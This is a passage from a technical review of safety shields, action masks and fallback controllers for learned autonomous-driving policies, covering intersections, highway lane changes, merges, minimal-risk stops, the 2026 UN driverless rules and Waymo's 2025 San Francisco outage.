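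In 10,000 simulations across five scenarios, the masked policies had no collisions. The learned policy without the mask had collisions, and in several scenarios it collided more often than a hand-written rule. In the busiest scenario, the masked policy was about as fast as the unmasked one and about twice as fast as the rule.

The unmasked policy was a weak baseline because it earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost only 1 for a collision. By the formula from the opening example, crossing then scores higher than never crossing whenever the crash probability is below 50%. The simulated drivers reacted to the ego vehicle, but they followed the same model that the program had used to calculate its table, so the experiment provides little evidence about drivers who behave differently.

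Pedestrians raise the same problem. *Safe Deep Q-Network for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (Mokhtari and Wagner, 2021) predicts pedestrians' paths from noisy observations and masks actions that would lead to a collision. The car hit no pedestrians in two CARLA experiments on left turns, one of which used intersections with a different layout from those in training. *Enhancing Safety for Autonomous Agents in Partly Concealed Urban Traffic Environments* (Haritz, Wanke and Liebig, 2024) combines a shield with a policy that receives only information the car could perceive, and reports greater safety than several baselines.

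### Drivers who break priority

A check that relies on right of way responds late to a driver who ignores it. Suppose a driver approaches a red light at 14 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². The driver could still stop until about 12 m before the line, so the check cannot confirm the violation until less than 0.9 s before the car crosses it. In that time, an ego vehicle at 10 m/s covers about 9 m, and a high-level policy that chooses once a second may not make another decision. A faster low-level check or a fallback controller can stop the ego vehicle only if the vehicle is more than about 11 m from the conflict area when the violation is confirmed.

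Isele and colleagues use a statistical margin instead. They assume that other drivers' movements follow a known distribution and that nobody tries to cause a crash. They use Chebyshev's inequality to bound the probability that a car strays more than k standard deviations in the dangerous direction at 1/(2k²). Their target of six standard deviations gives a bound of 1.4% per car, or 7% for five cars. The true probability is probably much smaller, because the bound holds for distributions of many shapes. But a driver who runs a red light may not fit the assumed distribution.

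Huang's method could have the opposite problem. If most drivers in the simulator brake when the ego vehicle pulls out, the network learns to predict braking. The mask may then allow turns that are safe only if the other driver yields.

Krasowski and colleagues make weaker assumptions about other drivers. Their program uses set-based prediction to calculate the earliest time each nearby vehicle could reach the conflict area, and treats the area as occupied from then on. It accepts a plan only if the ego vehicle stays out of the area after that time. Because the check does not assume that other drivers will give way, it can catch a priority violation before the ego vehicle enters.

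### Stopping inside the conflict area

When the ego vehicle follows another car through a junction and that car stops in a queue just beyond it, the ego vehicle may keep a safe distance by stopping in the conflict area. A check on following distance does not detect this failure. To prevent it, a check on the high-level decision must confirm that the whole vehicle will fit on the far side, while the vehicle can still stop before the conflict area.

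The fallback controller must also be able to get the car out of the intersection. Waiting, the default in the mask by Isele and colleagues, works at the edge of the intersection but may be dangerous in the middle. Krasowski and colleagues therefore use two fail-safe manoeuvres. The car either brakes fully to a standstill, or accelerates fully until it has left the intersection and then brakes. Their learned policy chooses a lane, a direction and an acceleration, normally every 0.4 s. A planner turns this choice into a trajectory, and the safety layer attaches one of the two manoeuvres to it.

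The whole plan must stay out of conflict areas that others could have reached and within the *invariably safe braking set* of its lane. This set contains the positions and speeds at which the car keeps a safe distance from the predicted vehicles and obeys the speed limit. If no new action meets both conditions, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre attached to its previous choice.

The model is optimistic about escaping by acceleration, because it allows 8 m/s². At that rate, the car in the point-of-no-return example would clear the area in 1.8 s, before the cross traffic arrives. Few cars can accelerate that hard, and this one would leave the intersection at over 70 km/h. In a town, the speed limit in the braking set would normally rule out that speed.

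Stopping in the middle of an intersection is sometimes reasonable. In one run, the car simulated by Bouton and colleagues entered the intersection while no approaching car posed a risk, waited there for two pedestrians to cross, and then drove on. Their table accounts for the chance that new traffic will appear during such a wait, but if the estimate of that chance is wrong for a particular intersection, the calculated risk of waiting there will also be wrong.

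### Waiting forever

A car that never enters the intersection violates no safety constraint, so a layer that checks only for safety does not intervene. Krasowski and colleagues measured how often this caution keeps a car from reaching its destination. They used traffic recorded at two crossroads and a T-junction in Aachen, Germany, and replaced one recorded car in each scenario with the ego vehicle. They trained separate policies with the full safety layer, with only one of its two tests, and with neither. Each cell of this table gives the share of test scenarios in which the car reached its goal, then the share in which it caused a collision.

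| Version | First crossroads | Second crossroads | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests | 29.9% / 0% | 25.3% / 0% | 28.8% / 0% |
| Lane test only | 75.8% / 1.9% | 54.6% / 4.6% | 71.2% / 2.4% |
| Intersection test only | 43.3% / 4.5% | 30.4% / 4.9% | 51.7% / 2.4% |
| Neither test | 65.9% / 4.1% | 44.4% / 7.2% | 75.0% / 1.4% |

The test set contained about 1,450 scenarios. Going by these percentages, the unprotected policy caused about 70 collisions and completed about 860 trips, while the fully protected one caused none and completed about 400, or nearly seven fewer completed trips for every collision avoided. Driving less can explain only part of the improvement, since 400 completed trips would have come with about 30 collisions at the unprotected policy's ratio of collisions to completed trips.

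Most of the delay comes from the intersection test. At both crossroads, the lane test alone raised the share of completed trips and reduced collisions. The intersection test treats the conflict area as occupied from the moment another car could reach it. A stopped car 4 m away could reach it in 1 s by accelerating at 8 m/s². If the ego vehicle is waiting at the edge and must travel 13 m to clear the area, it needs 1.8 s even at the same acceleration, so it cannot go while the other car stands there. Two cars using this test could block each other indefinitely.

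The recorded cars did not react to the ego vehicle, so none could yield to it. The experiment also excluded pedestrians and cyclists, and the policy received exact positions, with no blind spots. The results omit a fourth site, a more complex T-junction, because the protected car mostly stopped there.

The experiment by Isele and colleagues could not reveal this kind of deadlock, because the 20 s timeout began counting only when the mask first allowed the car to go. Timeouts still became more common during training because the policy waited for larger gaps. A larger timeout penalty can reduce waiting when the mask allows the car to go, but it cannot help when the mask allows only waiting. In that case, designers have to change the check.

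Alsharman argues that overreacting to unlikely threats makes driving worse and endangers safety. Krasowski and colleagues suggest adding traffic rules to the check, so that the ego vehicle can go when others must give way. This would probably keep the vehicle from getting stuck at many junctions, but would weaken the protection against drivers who fail to give way.

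## Failures on highways

Braking hard in fast highway traffic may cause a crash behind the car, whereas a car that stops before a junction is usually out of danger. Highway traffic moves in one direction, so the risk depends mostly on how much the vehicles' speeds differ. Braking reduces the speed difference with a slower car ahead but increases it with a faster car behind.

### Changing lanes in front of a faster car

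Suppose the ego vehicle, travelling at 25 m/s, moves into the left lane 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 35 m/s. The other driver needs one second to react before braking at 8 m/s².

| Ego vehicle after the lane change | Result |
|---|---|
| Brakes at 4 m/s² | The other car hits it, going 13 m/s faster |
| Holds its speed | The other car hits it, going 4.5 m/s faster |
| Accelerates at 2 m/s² | No collision, with about 3 m to spare |

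Braking makes this collision worse, and accelerating works only if the road ahead is clear, so the safety layer must reject the lane change before it begins. With the same reaction time and equal brakes, the safe-distance formula requires a gap of about 73 m, which is also enough if the ego vehicle brakes hard in its new lane.

In *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing* (2018), Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues described an early check of this kind. Their learned policy received 13 numbers describing the traffic and chose manoeuvres that kept the car close to a desired speed. The program tested the manoeuvres in descending order of Q-value, and the car carried out the first one that passed. Mirchevska and colleagues reported no collisions in simulation and better performance than a complex rule-based driver.

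In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020) used 5.1 hours of German highway recordings, replacing one car at a time with the ego vehicle. The policy had to reach the position that the replaced car had reached after about 12.5 s. It could change lanes or stay in its lane, and the safety layer checked each manoeuvre with set-based prediction. If no manoeuvre passed, a cruise controller with its own safety proof kept the car in its lane.

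The protected policies caused no collisions in training or testing, and they learned faster than the unprotected ones, which needed three million training steps. However, the reward calculated safe distances using optimistic values for reaction time (0.32 s) and braking (11.5 m/s²). With these values, the follower in the example needs only 37 m, about half the distance calculated above.

Later work still constrained learned choices with fixed safety conditions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning-based Driving Policy Design for Autonomous Vehicles on Highways* (2023) set the safety conditions for a Q-learning policy with a finite state machine, which is a set of driving modes with rules for moving between them. Wang and Althoff applied set-based checks directly to control commands and planned a fail-safe trajectory alongside each intended one.

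### Cut-ins and cars close behind

A check on the ego vehicle's own lane changes cannot stop another driver from cutting in. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s when a car pulls in 15 m ahead at 25 m/s. The gap is less than half the 32 m that the safe-distance formula requires with a reaction time of 0.5 s. If the new leader holds its speed, the ego vehicle can avoid hitting it by braking at only 1 m/s² after that half second. If the leader brakes hard instead, the gap is too short to prevent a collision, as in the earlier example with 20 m between the cars. The ego vehicle should therefore start restoring the gap at once, normally by braking.

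Hard braking can cause a rear-end collision when another car follows closely. Suppose a car follows the ego vehicle at the same speed, 10 m back, and its driver reacts after one second. If the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², the follower hits it at a speed difference of 8 m/s, even when braking equally hard. If the ego vehicle brakes at 2 m/s², the follower can avoid a collision by braking at 4 m/s², with 8 m to spare. Whether braking helps therefore depends on how hard the ego vehicle brakes, but a single "Slower" action cannot distinguish hard braking from gentle braking.

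MoE-RM-SRL, the system that *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* presents, tests the gaps to four neighbours: the cars ahead and behind in the current lane, and those ahead and behind in the adjacent lane. Its table of permitted actions has 16 rows, one for each combination of results. They reduce to eight cases:

| Gap ahead | Gap behind | Both gaps in adjacent lane | Permitted actions |
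|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | safe | Faster, Idle, Slower, LaneChange |
| safe | safe | not both safe | Faster, Idle, Slower |
| safe | unsafe | safe | Faster, Idle, LaneChange |
| safe | unsafe | not both safe | Faster, Idle |
| unsafe | safe | safe | Slower, LaneChange |
| unsafe | safe | not both safe | Slower |
| unsafe | unsafe | safe | LaneChange |
| unsafe | unsafe | not both safe | Idle |

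The last line covers three of the 16 rows, including the one in which all four tests fail. The only permitted action is then Idle, which keeps the current speed. Yet the table forbids Idle when the gap ahead is unsafe and the gap behind is safe. A second car too close behind does not lengthen the gap ahead, so Idle is a default here and has not been shown to be safe.

For example, the ego vehicle might be travelling at 10 m/s, 6 m behind a car moving at 6 m/s, with another car 1 m behind the ego vehicle and no room in the next lane. If the ego vehicle keeps choosing Idle, it hits the car ahead after 1.5 s. Braking at about 1.4 m/s² would just avoid that collision. If the car behind started at the ego vehicle's speed and braked hard after one second, any rear collision would be at a relative speed of 1.4 m/s or less.

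MoE-RM-SRL chooses among the permitted actions with up to 11 value networks. One covers all four actions, four each leave out one action, and six each leave out two. Suppose the table permits only Slower. If the full network selects Faster, the program switches to the network without Faster. If that network selects LaneChange, the program switches to the one that covers only Slower and Idle. If that one selects Idle, the car carries out Slower, the only action left.

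An ordinary mask on one network would also select Slower. The 11 networks can lead to a different choice when several actions are safe, because each has learned its own values. But the published update trains each network as if the car will keep choosing from that network's short list, although the full network proposes an action again at the next step, an eighth of a second later. The network for Slower and Idle therefore estimates the value of a situation as if the car could never change lanes again.

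The tests ran in CARLA with ordinary traffic and with traffic in which cars in the adjacent lane sometimes forced their way in. An aggressive driver near the ego vehicle did this with a probability of one in nine and at most once per trip. The table below gives the share of trips without a collision. "Single check" is a baseline modelled on the method of Mirchevska and colleagues, and "mapping" is a set of rules that adapts the safety tests to more complicated lane positions.

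| Scenario | No check | Single check | Single check with mapping | MoE-RM-SRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 8.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Merging | 97.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Exiting | 62.1% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Two lanes, forced cut-ins | 5.0% | 38.0% | 87.5% | 92.9% |
| Merging, forced cut-ins | 62.0% | 89.7% | 88.5% | 95.4% |
| Exiting, forced cut-ins | 27.5% | 66.6% | 85.8% | 92.7% |

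The single check had no collisions in ordinary two-lane traffic, but with forced cut-ins, 38.0% of trips were collision-free. Adding the mapping raised this share to 87.5%. One of the mapping's rules probably explains much of the improvement. If a car ahead is close to the lane marking, the front test passes only when the gaps ahead in both lanes are safe, so the ego vehicle can respond while the other car is still changing lanes.

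The 11 networks seem to matter more in the ablation study, which removes one part at a time. In two-lane traffic with forced cut-ins, the collision-free share fell from 92.9% to 38.8% without the networks, to 37.7% without the mapping and to 87.1% without the reward machine. The reward machine is a set of rules that rewards speed only while the gaps are safe. But the single check with mapping reached 87.5% without the 11 networks. Removing them in the ablation may also have removed the safety check, which would explain the much larger drop.

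Even the full system collided on 7.1% of trips in this test, and on 13.4% in multi-lane traffic with forced cut-ins. The paper reports no collisions during its two-lane training with forced cut-ins and does not explain the difference. Its conclusion that the system remains collision-free in both training and deployment holds only for the ordinary traffic.

The test conditions were also far from a real highway. The ego vehicle could not exceed 10 m/s, and the other cars started at 5 to 6 m/s. A car needs nine times the braking distance at 30 m/s that it needs at 10 m/s. All positions and speeds came directly from the simulator, and the only sensor was a collision detector. If no car was within 50 m behind, the program assumed a stationary one at that distance. This could be dangerous at highway speeds. The lane change in the first example requires 73 m, but the program would treat a car approaching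 at 35 m/s from 60 m back as stationary. Krasowski and colleagues gave their policy a range of 150 m.

### A lane change that becomes unsafe halfway

A gap can close after the ego vehicle has started to move into it, for instance because the car behind accelerates. Braking rarely helps then, because the ego vehicle still blocks part of both lanes and braking increases the closing speed. The ego vehicle has to either finish the lane change or return, depending on which lane has room.

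Krasowski and colleagues did not allow their policy to abandon a lane change. The manoeuvre takes about 2 s, so the safety check has to cover all of it in advance. This restriction avoids indecision in the middle of the road, but leaves the policy no alternative if another driver does something the prediction excluded.

Hegde and Bouroche (2025), in *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields*, repeat the check during the manoeuvre. Their cars are connected, meaning that they exchange positions and speeds by radio. The hybrid shield corrects speed by solving a small optimisation problem and controls lane changes with rules. For the car behind in the target lane, it calculates the margin

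$$h = \Delta x - (\tau v + x_{\text{buffer}})$$

where Δx is the gap, v is the speed of the car behind, τ is a time headway of 0.5 s and the buffer allows for acceleration. The margin must be positive, and it may shrink by at most 3.25% from one check to the next:

$$h_{t+1} \ge (1 - 0.0325)\, h_t$$

With 15 checks a second, the follower in the first example closes the gap by 0.67 m between checks. This is acceptable only if the margin is at least 20.5 m, so the gap has to be about 38 m. If the test fails partway through the lane change, the controller steers the car back to the centre of its current lane.

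The shield tracks the car ahead and two cars in the target lane, but not the car behind in the original lane, which may have closed the gap in the meantime. Hegde and Bouroche assume that every vehicle is connected and that messages arrive without delay or loss, so the gap is less likely to close than it would be among human drivers.

MoE-RM-SRL compares the cars behind in both lanes. The ego vehicle can complete a lane change if it is near the lane marking, the car behind it in its current lane is too close, and the adjacent lane is clear. Another published rule picks the lane with more room if the cars behind in both lanes are too close. But the action table has already removed LaneChange in that case, so this rule apparently never takes effect.

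### A merge lane that ends

A car on a merge lane has limited room to wait for a better gap. Suppose it enters a merging section 100 m long at 25 m/s. Stopping at a comfortable 4 m/s² takes 78 m, so the car has 22 m, or less than a second, to find a gap before it has to start braking. If it brakes at 8 m/s² instead, it has about 61 m.

Braking prevents the car from running off the end of the lane but makes merging harder. Accelerating from a standstill to 25 m/s at 3.5 m/s² takes about 7 s, during which traffic at a steady 25 m/s gains 89 m on the car. The gap behind the car has to be at least 89 m plus a safe following distance. The high-level policy should therefore look for a gap while the car is still on the ramp, where a small change of speed can bring the car alongside one.

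Hegde and Bouroche tested their shield on a simulated on-ramp with a 100 m merging section. They trained policies with and without the shield, then ran the best ones for 100 episodes.

| Traffic | Crashes without shield | Crashes with shield | Speed without shield | Speed with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light (2 to 6 cars) | 6.3 | 0 | 27.7 m/s | 28.4 m/s |
| Moderate (4 to 8 cars) | 5 | 0 | 27.3 m/s | 26.5 m/s |

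The shield prevented the crashes with little loss of speed. However, Hegde and Bouroche left out traffic with more than eight cars because it might not offer enough chances for a safe lane change. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when no gap appears before the lane ends.

In ordinary traffic, MoE-RM-SRL had no collisions but failed to merge on 10.2% of trips. It also missed about one exit in five. None of its four safety tests checks for the end of the lane. A designer could represent the end as a stationary car so that the front test would make the ego vehicle slow down in time.

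A fallback that only keeps its distance from the car ahead may not be enough during a merge. In the same experiments, a learned policy with a rule-based takeover controller of this kind avoided collisions on only 48.2% of ordinary merging trips. It avoided them on 85.3% of trips with forced cut-ins, even though the cut-ins should have made the task harder. The low score may therefore be due more to a poor training run than to a weakness in the fallback.

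Traffic can also change after training. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, adds a run-time shield to a learned policy without retraining it. The shield starts each trip with a budget for risk, measured by how close the ego vehicle comes to other vehicles. At each step, it calculates the permitted cost of the next action:

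$$\tau_t = \frac{R_t}{T - t + \epsilon}\; g(d_t, \Delta_t)$$

Here R is the remaining budget, T − t is the number of steps left, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The factor g is at most 1 and shrinks when traffic becomes dense or changes quickly. If the proposed action's cost exceeds τ, the shield replaces it with a less risky action.

With a budget of 2 and 40 steps, the first action can have a cost of up to 0.05 if g is 1. If the car uses half the budget in the first ten steps, the limit falls to 0.033. If it uses nothing until the last step, the last action can have a cost of almost 2. The total stays within budget, but the formula lets a cautious car take a much larger risk at the end of the trip, which on a merge lane may be where the lane runs out. The factor g can reduce this risk but may not remove it.

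Because the learned policy stays the same, the experiment isolates the effect of the shield better than comparisons between separately trained systems. The collision rates were:

| Change in traffic | Merging: no shield | Merging: shield | Highway: no shield | Highway: shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.05% | 5.0% | 0.20% |
| Mild | 12.3% | 0.84% | 9.3% | 0.13% |
| Average | 19.9% | 1.91% | 9.9% | 0.75% |
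| High | 2.5% | 1.98% | 10.0% | 0.95% |

The shield reduced collisions in every row, but its advantage in merging almost disappeared under the strongest change in traffic. This was mostly because the unprotected policy's collision rate fell from 19.9% to 2.5%, which the paper does not explain. The shield's own rate rose about fortyfold from the unchanged traffic to the most changeable. In every row for merging, the paper also reports identical spreads for the collision rate, a proximity score and the minimum distance. Three different quantities are unlikely to vary by exactly the same amount, so the reported spreads are a poor guide to how certain the results are.

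Tomashevskiy's proof that each action stays within its limit assumes that an acceptable fallback action always exists. A car nearing the end of a merge lane, with traffic alongside and another car close behind, may have no such action.

### Boxed in behind slow traffic

A car stuck behind slow traffic does not trigger a safety layer, and neither does one that waits forever at an intersection. This becomes a problem if the car needs to reach an exit or leave a lane that is about to end. Zhang, Yurtsever and Redmill (2025) studied a simple version of this situation in *Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. The ego vehicle starts in the far-left lane behind a slow car, with another slow car blocking the lane to its right. Both slow cars hold the same speed for the whole trip.

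The flat policy learned to follow the car ahead and never escaped. The hierarchical policy slowed down, which lowered the reward at first but opened a way out, then changed lanes twice and overtook both cars. The discount factor was 0.8, so a reward ten decisions away kept only about 11% of its weight, which probably made the detour unattractive to the flat policy. More random exploration did not solve the problem. During the first stage of training, the high-level policy could choose a new goal only after reaching the current one, so it had to pursue each detour long enough to observe the result.

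The hierarchical policy escaped on 293 of 300 test trips (97.67%) and had accidents on seven (2.33%). The flat policy had no accidents. The hierarchical policy averaged 13.4 m/s, and the flat policy averaged 10.3 m/s. Zhang and colleagues used no safety layer and suggest adding safety constraints in future work.

Such a layer might prevent some of the seven accidents, but it could also block the escape. When one car is alongside and another is too close behind, MoE-RM-SRL's table permits only Faster and Idle, so the ego vehicle cannot slow down and move in behind the car beside it. A layer that permits gentle braking when the car behind has room to respond would allow this maneuver.

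## Fallback stops on public roads

Most fallback controllers that researchers test in simulators can end a trip by stopping the car, and the simulation usually ends there too. On a public road, the car stays where it is until it can continue or somebody moves it, and other drivers have to get around it. The evidence about such stops comes from robotaxis. There is no public evidence that robotaxi companies use the hierarchical designs studied in research, so their experience is relevant to choosing a fallback but not to judging how well those designs drive.

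### Where an automated car may stop

The term *minimal risk condition* comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International that defines the levels of driving automation. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) gives the definition at the time as a condition to which a user or an automated driving system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be completed".

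That wording does not mention stopping. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2022) explains that in a later edition, the minimal risk condition is basically where the vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. At levels 4 and 5, the automated system, not a human driver, is responsible for reaching that condition. A March 2022 definition on the *Minimal risk condition* page of BSI, the British standards body, calls it a "stable, stopped condition".

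Despite the name, these definitions require only a reduced risk, not the lowest possible one. They also don't specify where the vehicle must stop. In BSI's examples, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway may pull onto the hard shoulder and stop gently, and a slow urban shuttle with a damaged front lidar (a laser sensor) might stop immediately.

The two simplest manoeuvres in ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) are the straight stop and the in-lane stop. In a straight stop, the car brakes with its wheels pointing straight ahead. A car braking this way at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s travels 50 m, and on a bend with a radius of 500 m it ends up about 2.5 m to one side, mostly outside its lane. An in-lane stop avoids this, but the car needs working steering and the lane's position.

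A better place to stop usually takes longer to reach, and the car has to drive with its fault in the meantime. A rough formula for the total crash risk is

$$R \approx m\,t_m + w\,t_w$$

where m is the crash risk per second while the car drives with the fault, t_m is the time it needs to reach the stopping place, w is the risk per second of standing there, and t_w is the wait for help. Suppose a car on a highway can stop in its lane in 8 s, reach the shoulder in 30 s or reach a parking area in 120 s. It then waits 1,000 s. The risk per second of standing still is one in 100,000 in the lane, one in a million on the shoulder and zero in the parking area. With these invented numbers, the total risks are:

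| Risk per second of driving with the fault | Stop in lane | Shoulder | Parking area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 3.1% | 12% |

Each row has a different best choice, so a car that misjudges its own fault may stop in the wrong place. The best choice also depends on how long help takes to arrive. If it takes 100 s, stopping in the lane becomes the best choice in the middle row too, at about 0.2%. The formula counts only crashes that involve the stopped car, so it omits other harms, such as delaying an ambulance behind it.

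### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the first international rules for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* explains that the forum voted twice because two overlapping groups of countries have separate agreements. Members of the 1958 agreement recognise one another's vehicle approvals, which the 1998 agreement, used by the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for.

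GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the version for the 1958 agreement as UN Regulation No. 185. A UN official told the news agency AFP that he expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027. The other version is Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The law firm Bennett Jones expected it to take effect sooner, but notes that it will not bind anyone in Canada until the transport ministry writes it into national standards (*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

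The European Commission (2022) issued the European Union's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. According to a later amendment, the original scheme was for small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year.

The UN text uses the name *mitigated risk condition*, which fits the definition better. According to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the text sets out when a car must reach this condition, but not how or where it should end up. Under the draft guidance, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. Its example stopping places range from the car's own lane to the shoulder, a highway exit or the nearest parking spot. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes clarifying that when a car leaves the conditions it was designed for, the system must aim for a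 safe place where traffic rules allow a stop, with or without a human on standby.

Manufacturers may have to apply the regulation before this guidance is final. Under the timetable in UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum is due to consider the document in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, two months after the regulation is expected to start.

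There may also be a gap in reporting. The manufacturer has to tell the authorities if a car needed to reach a mitigated risk condition and failed. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from April, points out that the text required no report under this heading if a car stopped in an unsafe place. The text also did not define an unsafe place, so a car that stopped across a junction could count as a success. The forum amended the fallback requirements in June, so SAE's criticism may not fully apply to the adopted version.

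The rules leave the stopping place open, so much depends on how well each manufacturer justifies its choice. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management, show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and keep monitoring it on the road. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, supported the rules overall but objected that the draft gave no guidance on how many "reasonably foreseeable" situations a manufacturer must cover. The Alliance has an interest in lighter rules, but its objection is fair, because a manufacturer could test thousands of stops by a single car without testing what happens when several hundred cars stop at once.

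### After a collision

Pulling over usually disrupts traffic less than stopping in the lane, but it can be the worst choice after a crash. If a person is lying under or against the car, pulling over at only 2 m/s would drag them 6 m in three seconds. The sensors may not detect the person because they mostly face outward. The draft UN text therefore required the car to remain stationary after a collision unless a "road safety agent" directed otherwise.

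The Alliance objected that this seems to assume such agents are close by and arrive at once, while emergency response times vary widely across the United States. A car that waits half an hour in a fast lane may cause a second crash. Remaining stopped still seems the better default, because the car can warn approaching drivers with its hazard lights but can do nothing for a person it has already dragged. The rule also works only if the car detects the collision. A system that misclassifies a person as debris, or misses a light impact, will choose a stopping place as if there had been no collision.

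### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operated about 1,000 cars there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

In its own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. That Saturday, so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed responses added to the congestion.

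*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. AP's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that some cars had stopped before the crossing and others in the conflict area inside the intersection, where drivers had to swerve around them.

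Waymo then suspended service in the area and directed the cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to its depots in waves. This second fallback took into account where the cars would end up and the emergency vehicles that needed to pass.

Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The four-way-stop rule therefore seems to have often worked, but Waymo does not say how many crossings went badly. If 99% went well, about 70 did not, and 70 blocked crossings could make traffic much worse in a city that is already gridlocked.

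A backlog of this kind can appear suddenly. In an invented example, remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If an outage raises requests to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait five minutes. Halving the requests to 30 a minute would prevent the queue. A method that worked in smaller outages, as Waymo says this one did, can therefore fail in a larger one.

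The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Stanford CIS noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to release certain cars first. If the car at the front of a line sent its request last and staff answer requests in order of arrival, no car in the line can move until they reach that request. Stanford CIS adds that the order is hard to manage if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

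Axios raises the loss of mobile phone networks as another possible cause. The power failure also knocked these out, and robotaxis may be a hazard when they lose contact with their remote staff. Waymo's account mentions the spike in requests but not the networks. Shortening the queue of requests would not help a car that has lost its connection.

Either way, the same event made cars need help and made help harder to get, much as shared faults limit a Simplex design. This could happen without any part of a car breaking. California DMV's *Second Modified Regulatory Text*, a draft of the state's new rules, defines a system failure relevant to driving as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from driving reliably on a sustained basis. A working car that is waiting for an answer does not obviously fit that definition. It may not be in a minimal risk condition either, because it is still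 set to finish its trip.

Three days after the outage, Waymo announced fleet-wide software updates that tell the cars about regional power failures so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures and more training for first responders, and says it has trained over 25,000 of them. The updates should shorten the queue if they reduce the number of requests, but they help less when a car still needs an answer and cannot get one. The problem will also grow with the fleets. AFP reports that the International Energy Agency counted 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

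### Checks from outside the car

Waymo's confirmation request is a safety layer because a person can review the driving software's choice before the car acts on it. The company says it introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and is now adapting them to its current scale.

Having staff confirm fewer of the car's choices means fewer delays but may let some mistakes through. If staff correct one choice in a thousand, dropping 5,000 confirmation requests would let through about five mistakes. Waymo does not publish the human check's intervention rate, which is how often a confirmation changes what the car does, so outsiders cannot judge whether fewer delays justify the added mistakes.

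The *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment* (2026) from Motional, another robotaxi developer, has separate terms for a minimal risk maneuver, an emergency stop and remote vehicle assistance. The distinction is useful because the three have different weaknesses. An emergency stop is quick but may leave the car in a bad place, a minimal risk maneuver needs enough working equipment to reach a better one, and remote assistance needs a connection and a person who is free.

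Waymo's account of the outage does not mention a second onboard driving system that takes over when a car's request gets no answer, though the cars may well have one. To help a car waiting in the middle of an intersection, such a system would need something like the accelerating fail-safe manoeuvre that Krasowski and colleagues tested in simulation, and would have to perform it without waiting for approval.

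## Comparing the combined system with the learned policy alone

Outsiders cannot judge Waymo's human checks without the company's data. In a simulator, researchers can measure what a safety layer changes by running the same traffic with the layer on and then off. Few of the studies described so far make this comparison in full.

### Four controllers on the same scenarios

Researchers test four controllers on the same fixed list of scenarios: the learned policy alone, the fallback controller alone, the combined system and a random selector. Each scenario specifies where every road user starts and a random seed, the number from which the simulator generates all later random events.

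The learned policy alone gives the collision rate that the safety layer must reduce. The fallback controller alone shows how much safety a car gains from driving cautiously. If its results match those of the combined system, the learned policy contributes nothing. The random selector hands over to the fallback controller as often as the combined system does, but at random moments. If it prevents as many collisions, the monitor's timing has no value, and the car is safer only because a cautious controller drives part of the time. For a system like H-CtRL, which picks among several controllers, the random selector chooses among the same ones at random.

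*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) reports a similar comparison using a simulated robot arm. A policy proposes movements, a learned model ranks them by predicted progress and risk, and a shield with no learned parts rejects those that fail fixed checks. Each version ran for 600 episodes with the same seeds.

| Version | Completed | Collided | Got stuck | Fallback frequency |
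|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Policy and shield | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Policy and ranking | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| Policy, ranking and shield | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| Random choice and shield | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |

The shield accounts for most of the safety. Adding the ranking to it lowers the collision rate only from 4% to 3%, or from about 24 episodes to 18, which could easily be chance. The ranking mainly helps the arm finish its task. Zhong and colleagues note that the full system's completion rate is not significantly higher than that of the ranking without a shield (62% against 59%). However, the full system collides in 3% of episodes and the ranking without a shield in 9%, a difference far larger than chance would explain.

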